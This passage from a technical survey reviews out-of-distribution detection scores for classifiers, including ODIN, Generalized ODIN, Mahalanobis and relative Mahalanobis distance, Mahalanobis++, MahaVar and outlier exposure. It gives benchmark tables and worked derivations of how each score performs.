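| CIFAR-10 | cropped | DenseNet | 34.7 | 4.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cropped | Wide ResNet | 38.9 | 23.4 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | resized | DenseNet | 40.8 | 7.5 | 94.1 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | cropped | DenseNet | 67.8 | 17.3 | 83.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | resized | DenseNet | 82.2 | 44.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
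| CIFAR-100 | resized | Wide ResNet | 79.2 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 84.0 |

The first row is the paper's headline result. In the last row, ODIN still helps, but more than half of the novel images pass as known. ODIN's performance also depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet, its FPR95 is 4.3% with the DenseNet and 23.4% with the Wide ResNet. The Wide ResNet was the better classifier, with an error rate of 3.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with the DenseNet's 4.8%.

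With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the resized images are much harder to detect than the cropped ones. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because a crop shows only a local patch, while a resized image keeps the overall layout of a CIFAR image. Resizing can also leave artefacts that a detector might pick up. ODIN's largest gains were on random noise. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 99.2% of Gaussian noise images as known under maximum softmax probability and 1.0% under ODIN.

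### Tuning on the outliers

Besides the threshold, ODIN has two settings, the temperature and ε. For each novel dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random images and tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images and tested on the rest. Each result in the table therefore comes from a detector tuned to the same kind of novelty it was tested on. Users cannot tune ODIN this way if they do not know what kind of novel inputs they will get.

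They reply in appendix H that the choice of tuning data matters little. They tuned ODIN for CIFAR-10 on one novel dataset at a time and tested it on all seven. With the DenseNet, FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet was 7.5% for six of the seven tuning sets, including two kinds of random noise. Tuning on the seventh set, cropped LSUN scenes, raised it to 14.9%, compared with 40.7% for maximum softmax probability. With the Wide ResNet, FPR95 was between 25.5% and 27.9% for the same six sets and 32.9% for cropped LSUN, compared with 45.6% for maximum softmax probability.

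The DenseNet results agree so closely because tuning on those six datasets gave the same settings, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014, while cropped LSUN gave ε = 0. This is decent evidence for scenes, noise and Tiny ImageNet. But appendix H covers only CIFAR-10 classifiers, and none of its seven datasets consists of classes held out from the same collection as the known classes.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) reports a stricter test on many more combinations. Each detector's settings and threshold were chosen on one outlier dataset and its accuracy was measured on another, with known and novel inputs counting equally, so that guessing scores 50%. Overfitting to the tuning outliers was clearest in an ordinary two-way classifier trained to tell them from the known images. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average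 accuracy fell to 68% when a third dataset supplied the outliers. ODIN has far fewer settings to overfit and was the best method on larger images, though its average accuracy there was still below 80%.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for outlier tuning data. They fix T at 1,000 for ordinary ODIN and choose ε using known images only, taking the value that raises the total score of a held-out set the most:

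ε* = the ε that maximises the sum of S(x̃) over held-out known images

"Generalized ODIN" argues that a perturbation size that greatly raises the scores of known images should be enough to separate them from novel ones. This relies on ODIN's original observation that the scores of novel images rise less, which the procedure never checks. The search covers only six sizes, from 0.0025 to 0.08.

Their other change replaces the fixed temperature with one that the network learns for each image. The logit of class i becomes a quotient:

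fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

Here hᵢ measures how well the feature vector matches class i, and g is a single number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same features. The idea comes from conditional probability. A softmax output is the probability of a class given that the input is known, which equals the probability of "this class and known" divided by the probability of "known". For a novel image these might be 0.09 and 0.1, which would give a misleading softmax output of 0.9. Hsu and colleagues hope that h and g will behave like these two probabilities, respectively, and they use the largest hᵢ as the score. They acknowledge that the structure encourages this behavior but doesn't guarantee it. Generalized ODIN is also not post-hoc, because it requires training the classifier with a different last layer. In the version below, where hᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the feature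 vector and a class vector, the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.9%.

The next table compares the methods with DenseNets. Hsu and colleagues reported the share of novel images caught, converted here to FPR95 in percent.

| Known data | Novel data | ODIN tuned on outliers | ODIN without outliers | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
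| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN loses most of its advantage without outliers to tune on, which is hard to reconcile with appendix H. Against cropped Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC was 88.2%, even lower than the 92.1% for maximum softmax probability. But the comparison with tuned ODIN is rough, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from the paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector, so the trained networks differ. The share caught in the first row also had a standard deviation of 16 points over three training runs. In the third row, ODIN does better without outliers, which also suggests that tuning is not the only factor.

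Generalized ODIN's lead disappears when the novel images differ only in class. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes of object from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. On photographs of the other 172 classes, both versions of ODIN did worse than maximum softmax probability, with an AUROC of 69.9% for ODIN without outlier tuning and 69.8% for Generalized ODIN, compared with 75.1%. On sketches of the 173 known classes, both did better than maximum softmax probability, with 80.7% for ODIN and 84.5% for Generalized ODIN, compared with 75.5%.

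### Eighty classes known, twenty novel

Liang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the original paper. They randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 to serve as novel data (CIFAR-20).

| Network | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 80.4 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
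| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 82.4 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 78.1 |

ODIN lowered FPR95 by two to four points. With the same DenseNet but cropped Tiny ImageNet as the novel data, it lowered FPR95 by fifty points, from 72.9% to 22.7%.

The appendix lists the best settings for each dataset. For CIFAR-20, the best temperature was 1 for all three networks, and the best ε was 0.0002 or less. For every other set of real photographs, the best temperature was 1,000. At T = 1 and with so small a step, ODIN is almost the same as maximum softmax probability, so even when it was tuned for these novel classes, neither a high temperature nor a larger perturbation was worth using. These settings also limit the claim that the choice of tuning set matters little, since tuning on scenes would have given a very different temperature.

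Liang and colleagues attribute the result to the closeness of the two sets of images, which they describe as lying on the same manifold, roughly the same region of the space of possible images. They measured closeness with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two collections. The distance from CIFAR-80 was 0.057 to CIFAR-20, 0.095 to resized Tiny ImageNet and 0.40 to cropped Tiny ImageNet, and detection tended to be worse at smaller distances. But this measure compares images pixel by pixel, so it doesn't separate similarity of classes from similarity of framing and source.

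Their example of an individual failure comes closer to showing the cause. An apple, a known class, and a red pepper, a novel one, produce much the same logits across the plotted classes. For both, the second and third largest logits are close to the largest. Their suggested explanation is that the pepper shares features with some known classes.

Liang and colleagues also tested ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data. It lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%, but raised AUROC by less than a point, from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. They attributed the difference to the classifier's accuracy, which was about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. Even the small gain in AUROC depends on the network and settings. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Liang, Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC on CIFAR-100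 of 82.2% for ODIN and 87.2% for maximum softmax probability.

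## Mahalanobis distance and its relative version

Maximum softmax probability, energy and ODIN all depend on the logits, so they can miss an unusual feature that has little weight in the last layer. Mahalanobis distance can still reflect such a feature because it measures how far an input's feature vector lies from those of each known class. The statistic long predates neural networks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) turned it into an OOD score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

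### One cluster per class

Lee and colleagues run the trained network on its training images and compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c. They then compute a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, from the deviation of each feature vector z from the mean of its own class:

Σ = average over all training images of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ

This matrix describes how widely images of the same class scatter, and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new feature vector z to class c is

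d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The formula is easier to read one direction at a time. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the scatter is uncorrelated. Let aᵢ be the displacement of z from the class mean along direction i, and let λᵢ, the eigenvalue, be the variance of the training images along it. Then

d_c(z) = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + …

The Mahalanobis distance therefore measures each displacement in standard deviations. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input 3 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, and an input 3 units from the mean along the second has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36. The Euclidean distance is 3 for both.

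The score is the negative distance to the nearest class, S(z) = −min d_c(z), so a high score again means "probably known".

The argument for this choice starts from a link to softmax. If each class forms a Gaussian cluster with covariance Σ, and the classes are equally common, then the probability of class c given z is a softmax over the values −d_c(z)/2. Multiplying out the square gives

−d_c(z)/2 = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z

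The last term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might also form such clusters.

A softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, because other feature distributions lead to the same softmax. As evidence that the features are Gaussian, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, which matched the accuracy of the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But this only tests the Gaussian fit where the clusters border each other, and a detector also needs the fit to be right on their outer sides.

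### The house-number result

One of the two additions Lee and colleagues made to the plain Mahalanobis distance is a perturbation like ODIN's, except that it shifts the pixels to bring the features closer to the nearest class mean.

The second addition uses earlier layers of the network. Lee and colleagues fit separate class means and a separate covariance at the end of each block of layers, after averaging each feature map down to one number. The final score is a weighted sum of the scores from the layers:

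α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + …

Logistic regression fits the weights on 1,000 known and 1,000 novel validation images. The novel images come from the same dataset as the test images.

The table shows how each addition affected novelty detection for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the novel data. The middle column is 100 minus FPR95.

| Score | Novel images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
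| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| with perturbation | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| with several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| with both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The full Mahalanobis detector caught 96.4% of the house numbers, but the distance alone caught 54.5%, well below ODIN. The detector's lead comes from the two additions, and both have settings chosen on house numbers. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning on adversarially perturbed known images instead of novel ones. The detector then caught 75.8% of the house numbers, and ODIN caught 40.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the Mahalanobis detector's share fell from 91.9% to 41.9% when the tuning images were changed in this way.

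Without its tuning data, the method's performance drops much less on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. The experiments also omit the usual near-OOD test, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Later work has mostly dropped the additions and computes the distance from the last feature vector alone. The results below use this simpler form unless noted.

### Which directions carry the signal

The distance is a sum over directions, so parts of the sum can be tested separately as detectors. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) did this in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* for a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 512 features, again with house numbers as the novel data. The nine directions with the largest variance gave an AUROC of 88.1%, while the other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly more than all 512 together.

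Those 503 directions are nearly useless for telling the known classes apart. In a similar split, a classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all of them, while one using only the rest was 20.5% accurate. Kamoi and Kobayashi then ignored the classes and fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features. Distance from the overall mean gave an AUROC of 93.9%, the same as the original score. Detecting house numbers here therefore has little to do with which known class the image resembles.

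The pattern reverses for novel classes close to the known ones, where Mahalanobis distance does worse than maximum softmax probability. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The AUROC was 74.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 80.1% for maximum softmax probability. In a genomics benchmark, a network learns to assign short stretches of DNA to 10 classes of bacteria and then receives DNA from 60 other classes. The AUROC there was 53.1%, close to chance, for Mahalanobis distance and 66.5% for maximum softmax probability.

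Ren and colleagues computed each direction's average contribution to the Mahalanobis distance for known and novel CIFAR images. In the roughly 120 directions with the largest variance, the average was clearly higher for novel images. In the many other directions, the two averages were about the same, so these directions add random variation to the total distance without helping to separate novel images from known ones.

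The partial sums show the damage. As Ren and colleagues included more directions, starting from the largest variance, the AUROC climbed to 79.7% at 76 directions and then fell to about 75% with all of them. The distance that ignores classes, which had done so well on house numbers, had an AUROC of 52.9% here. (With the two datasets swapped, it still had 83.8%, so the class-blind signal doesn't always vanish for near classes.)

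### An example with 640 features

A calculation shows how one clear signal can be lost in a sum of many terms. Suppose a network has 640 features that are normally distributed within each class. Whitening rescales them so that, within each class, they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Mahalanobis distance then becomes ordinary Euclidean distance.

For a known input, the squared distance to its class mean is a sum of 640 squared standard normal numbers. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 640 and a standard deviation of √1280, about 36.

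Suppose a novel class has the same scatter as a known class, but its mean lies 5 standard deviations away along one feature. That feature's expected contribution to the distance from the known class rises from 1 to 26, which raises the expected distance from 640 to 665. The standard deviation of the distance grows slightly, to about 37.

The squared distance of a random novel input exceeds that of a random known input by 25 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √(1280 + 1380), or about 52. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. Treating the difference as normal gives Φ(25/52), or about 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, a squared distance of about 700, also accepts more than four fifths of novel inputs.

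A detector that used only the displaced feature would have an AUROC above 0.99, but someone would have to know in advance which feature that was. A rougher choice would still help, since keeping 120 features, including the displaced one, would give an AUROC of about 0.85.

A far novel class can be easy to detect because the distance sums over all the features, so many small differences add up, whereas a single large difference is hard to detect in the sum. Suppose the class's inputs lie only half a standard deviation away along each of the 640 features, which would be hard to notice on any one of them. The expected distance rises by 640 × 0.25 = 160, and the AUROC is about 0.998.

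Ren and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with 1,024 features. The two known classes differed only in the first feature, where their means were −1 and 1 and their standard deviation was 0.25. The novel classes had means of −3 and 3 in that feature, 8 standard deviations from the nearest known class. The calculation above predicts an AUROC of 0.83 for these numbers, and the simulation gave 0.831.

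### Subtracting a background

Relative Mahalanobis distance is the remedy that Ren and colleagues propose. It needs one more Gaussian, fitted to all training features without regard to class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If d₀(z) is the squared distance to this background, the relative distance to class c is

r_c(z) = d_c(z) − d₀(z)

and the score is −min r_c(z).

The subtraction amounts to a likelihood ratio. For a vector of n features, the logarithm of a Gaussian density is

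log p_c(z) = −½ d_c(z) − ½ log|Σ| − (n/2) log 2π

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Subtracting the same expression for the background leaves

log p_c(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ r_c(z) + ½ (log|Σ₀| − log|Σ|)

The last part is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by relative distance is the same as ranking them by how much better the best-fitting class matches their features than the background does.

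Subtracting d₀ from d_c removes the noise because a whitened feature on which all the known classes have the same mean contributes equally to both distances. Its variance within each class equals its overall variance, so the two contributions cancel. A feature that separates the classes has a larger overall variance, so its contribution to d₀ is small and most of its contribution to d_c remains.

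In the simulation, the contributions of 1,023 of the 1,024 features to the relative distance cancel almost exactly. On the first feature, in units of the within-class standard deviation, the known classes are centred at −4 and 4, and the overall variance is 1 + 16 = 17. A known input has an expected relative distance of 1 − 17/17 = 0. An input at the centre of a novel class, at 12 on the first feature, has a relative distance of (12 − 4)² − 12²/17, or about 55.5. The measured AUROC was 100%.

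On real data, the relative distance improves detection less. The table gives AUROCs from Ren and colleagues in percent. CLINC is a collection of requests to a voice or chat assistant, classified by the user's intent, and BERT is a language model. A dash marks networks without a trained classification layer, for which softmax is undefined.

| Known and novel data | Network | Plain | Relative | Softmax |
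|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Genomics | convolutional network | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | vision transformer, only pre-trained | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| CLINC | BERT, only pre-trained | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
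| CLINC | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

In the first three rows, the relative distance scores up to 16 points higher than the plain one but only 0.4 to 2.5 points higher than softmax, so most of the improvement just brings it level with the softmax baseline. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) found a similar pattern in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the average near-OOD AUROC was 58.9% for the plain distance, 80.2% for the relative one and 80.3% for softmax.

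Linderman and colleagues also give the background Gaussian a clearer meaning. In their model, the class means are random draws from a broad Gaussian, and the next input always has some chance of belonging to an unseen class, whose mean is drawn from the same Gaussian. They prove that, if the classes are tight compared with the spread of their means and have plenty of training images, half the relative score closely tracks the log odds of "known class" against "new class". The background Gaussian is therefore a guess that new classes appear in the same region and along the same directions as the old ones, which is sensible for near novel classes.

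The subtraction also cancels useful signal along with the noise when a novel class differs from the known ones along a feature on which the known classes' means coincide. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the house-number signal in such directions. Even so, Linderman and colleagues' results show no average loss on far-OOD data. Switching from the plain to the relative distance raised the average AUROC from 69.3% to 83.0% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and from 90.2% to 92.4% with CIFAR-10, and left it at 92.6% with ImageNet. In those networks, far classes apparently also differ along directions that separate the known ones.

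### When the plain distance is enough

The main counterexample to the case for the relative distance is a fine-tuned vision transformer. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on CIFAR-100 after it had been pre-trained on a large image collection. With CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROCs were 99.9% for the plain distance and 98.8% for the relative one.

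Before the same transformer was fine-tuned, the plain distance again did poorly, scoring 67.2%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labelled images removes features that don't help to separate classes. If so, little noise is left for the relative distance to subtract, and the subtraction can remove some signal.

In this comparison, the choice of network matters much more than the choice of score. The softmax result also rose by about twelve points, from 80.1% with the Wide ResNet to 92.3% with the fine-tuned transformer, whereas choosing between the two distances changes the result by about one point.

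Fine-tuning didn't make the plain distance work well on every dataset. On the genomics data, a BERT model pre-trained on DNA and then fine-tuned reached an AUROC of 55.9% with the plain distance and 72.0% with the relative one. Training the convolutional network on this data for longer lowered the plain distance's AUROC from 66.2% after 50,000 steps to 53.1% after 500,000, while accuracy on held-out sequences from the known classes rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

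### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The performance of the plain distance also varies a lot between good ImageNet classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two transformers on the near-OOD dataset NINCO. With SwinV2-B, which has an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1%, the distance had an FPR95 of 58.2%. With a ViT-B trained using a recipe called augreg, the accuracy was lower, at 84.5%, but the FPR95 was much better, at 31.3%.

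Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If a class forms a Gaussian cluster in a space with about a thousand dimensions, its feature vectors should all have nearly the same length. The lengths roughly fit this prediction in the augreg network, but in SwinV2-B they vary far more, both within and between classes.

The variation in length affects the score. In SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors get small distances whether they are known or novel, so the detector accepts novel inputs with short vectors as known. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the novel vectors and got worse when they shortened them. The energy score has the opposite bias and tends to flag short vectors as novel.

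This also explains some failures on simple images. A black or single-coloured image activates the network weakly and so produces a short vector. In a test on 17 kinds of synthetic image, using the distance as the score meant that at least 10% of the images were accepted as in-distribution for 10 kinds with SwinV2-B and for 14 kinds with a CLIP transformer.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

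ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The method then estimates the class means and the covariance from the rescaled training vectors, and is otherwise unchanged. With this change, both networks passed all 17 tests, and SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Correcting for feature length lowered the Mahalanobis distance's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% over 44 ImageNet networks and five novel datasets. The rate rose for three networks, a ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers, whose lengths needed no correction. The relative distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. After the correction, subtracting the background therefore no longer helps on average, though it still gives the better result on NINCO for some networks.

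Mahalanobis++ does not perform best on every near-OOD dataset. On SSB-hard, which consists of ImageNet categories outside the known 1,000, Mahalanobis++ with SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 62.0%. This was better than the plain distance's 81.4% but much worse than the energy score's 47.8%.

### Repairing the covariance

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 question the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of a transformer's features for all pairs of ImageNet classes and found that they differ more than sampling variation would explain. Giving each class its own matrix would avoid the assumption, but with 768 features, each matrix has 295,296 separate entries to estimate from only about 1,200 training images per class.

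Linderman and colleagues pull each class's covariance estimate towards the shared one to compensate. This wasn't enough on ImageNet, where the AUROC on near-OOD data was 70.7%, against 80.0% for relative Mahalanobis distance. A simpler version, which ignores correlations between features and lets the overall scatter differ between classes, reached 81.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has far more images per class, the full per-class matrices did slightly better than the relative distance, at 90.6% against 89.8%. The shared matrix describes the features wrongly, but it needs much less data to estimate.

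Small samples can make even one shared covariance matrix unreliable. With 150 classes and five examples of each, a classifier with 768 features has only 750 feature vectors to estimate from, so some directions have an estimated variance of zero and the matrix has no inverse. Shrinkage addresses this by blending the estimate with a simpler matrix. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that such corrections helped on all its text datasets with five examples per class. The uncorrected estimate was already competitive on a dataset of 150 intents with ten examples per class.

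In the same paper, novel requests became harder to detect as the number of known intents grew. Going from 3 to 20 known intents reduced the distance from a novel request to the nearest class mean by 20%, because more intents leave less empty space for a novel request to fall into.

In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) discard the directions with the smallest variance before inverting the covariance matrix. Because the distance divides by the variance, these directions magnify any noise. They keep enough directions to cover 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, depending on how quickly it falls off across directions, and this choice requires no novel images. They tested the method on three CLIP-type models (which learn from images paired with text) without fine-tuning them. On near-OOD data, the AUROC rose by less than one point for CIFAR-100 and by about two to three points for ImageNet.

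The gains were larger on far-OOD data for ImageNet, at five to eight points. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the house-number experiment, where the low-variance directions carried the signal. Which directions carry the signal seems to depend on the network and the data, so discarding directions by variance won't always help.

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the covariance matrix Σ for each test input. They take v, the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the low-variance directions, and replace Σ with Σ − vvᵀ. They argue that outliers in the training data inflate the variance along some directions, and that reducing it along v makes the distance more sensitive in that direction. They report better results than earlier methods in most of their tests on CIFAR and ImageNet.

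The algebra suggests a different explanation for the improvement. Writing p for vᵀΣ⁻¹v, the new inverse is

(Σ − vvᵀ)⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹vvᵀΣ⁻¹ / (p − 1)

Guo and colleagues expect p to be far above 1, in which case the correction lowers the squared distance instead of raising it. If the class means have almost no component in the low-variance directions, these directions contribute p to the original distance and the correction subtracts p²/(p − 1), which is about p + 1, so nearly all of their contribution disappears. The method would then work much like discarding these directions, and the benefit would come from removing noise.

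### Using the distances to all classes

The score so far uses only the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that a known input tends to be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while a novel input has no such clear favourite. The variance of the distances across classes is therefore higher for known inputs, and MahaVar adds it to the Mahalanobis++ score:

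S(z) = −min d_c(ẑ) + α · variance over classes of d_c(ẑ)

The weight α is chosen on validation data that includes novel images. VarRatio, a score from *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026), avoids this weight by using the ratio of the two quantities. The variance is a poor detector on its own, with an average AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet, and helps only in combination.

The next table gives Kim and Yoon's near-OOD results for ImageNet, as AUROCs in percent averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers.

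| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.5 | 78.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 71.5 | 85.6 |
| MahaVar | 73.0 | 86.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from normalising the length, and the variance adds about 1.5 points. On SSB-hard, ten years of work on scores has improved on maximum softmax probability by roughly two points in this comparison, and MahaVar still accepts 76% of the novel images at the 95% threshold.

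Kim and Yoon prove that known inputs have higher variance than novel ones if, among other conditions, the novel feature vector points well away from every class mean. A near novel input often violates this condition. A pickup truck whose features resemble those of a truck lies close to the truck mean and far from the means for birds and frogs, so its distances vary across classes much as a real truck's do. Under stronger assumptions, they show that the variance can still separate the pickup from a real truck if part of the pickup's feature vector lies outside the space spanned by the class means. This result does not apply to an image whose features differ from a truck's only within that space.

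## Outlier exposure during training

A post-hoc score can only use what the network already computes. If ordinary training left a network with no feature that separates pickups from trucks, no formula applied to its outputs can distinguish them. Outlier exposure changes the network by training it to make low-confidence predictions on outliers.

### The loss

Hendrycks and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms:

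loss = average over known images of (−log p_y) + λ · average over outliers of H(U; p)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. In the second, H(U; p) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the n classes and the softmax output:

H(U; p) = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n

It reaches its minimum, log n, when every class has a probability of 1/n. Written in logits, it becomes

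H(U; p) = log( exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ) ) − (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n

which is the negative energy minus the average logit. Its slope with respect to logit i is pᵢ − 1/n, so the term pushes down the logit of any class with more than its equal share of probability and pushes up the others.

Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives a photograph of a lamp the logits 4, 1 and 0, which make the probability of a cat 93.6%. The slopes of the term with respect to these logits are 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32. They add up to zero apart from rounding, so the term pulls the three logits together without directly changing their average, whereas the energy fine-tuning of Liu and colleagues does act on the overall level. On known images, the usual term still raises the correct logit and lowers the rest.

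The two terms conflict when an outlier looks like a known image. Suppose the network maps some trucks and some outliers to the same feature vector, where trucks have density a and outliers have density b. The loss at that point is lowest when

p_truck = (a + λb/n) / (a + λb)

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the ideal confidence is 100% where there are no outliers, 70% where outliers and trucks are equally dense, and 26% where outliers are nine times as dense as trucks. The maximum softmax probability therefore reflects how common known images are relative to these particular outliers. If a novel class falls in a region with no known images or outliers from training, the loss does not determine the confidence, and detection depends on how the network extrapolates.

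### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers for their CIFAR and house-number classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. For Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, without the images in ImageNet-1K. They fine-tuned the networks for five or ten passes over the known data.

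They made validation outliers, mostly by corrupting known images (shuffling patches, inverting colours, averaging two pictures), and used them to set λ to 0.5 for images. The method therefore had no setting tuned on the novel test datasets, unlike the original ODIN. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability in percent, averaged over eight or nine novel datasets.

| Known data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
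|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

These large gains extend to text. A classifier of newsgroup posts went from 82.7% to 97.7% after fine-tuning with Wikipedia sentences as outliers.

But the averages include easy test data, such as random noise and computer-generated blobs. The same experiments include four tests with novel classes closer to the known ones, and results on those tests vary widely.

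| Known data | Novel data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |

Outlier exposure failed most clearly on the scene classifier. To catch 95% of the novel scenes in Places69, the detector had to flag 87.5% of the known scenes, compared with 87.3% before outlier exposure. The training outliers came from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, so the network could satisfy the outlier term by learning to tell scenes from objects without learning to detect unfamiliar kinds of scenes.

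The failure on CIFAR-100 may have a different cause. Removing the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images leaves other photographs of the same classes in the collection. Training then lowers the classifier's confidence on some images of known classes, and there are more such images when the classifier has 100 classes than when it has ten.

The improvement on Tiny ImageNet seems suspiciously large. The outliers and novel images both come from the wider ImageNet collection, and a difference in how the known images were cropped and shrunk could have given the network an easy cue. The experiments don't show whether the improvement came from this cue or from better learning of the classes.

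### Which outliers help

Training on some kinds of outliers barely improves detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to known images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other novelties no better than before. Using images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Using real photographs instead raised it to 97.2%.

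The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. Fifty thousand of the tiny images worked nearly as well as the full collection. When CIFAR-10 was the known data and the outliers came from CIFAR-100, going from ten outlier classes to thirty raised the average area under the precision–recall curve (a measure that accounts for the rarity of novel inputs) from 78.5% to 85.1%. Twenty more classes added only 0.2 points. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting novel inputs when its outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

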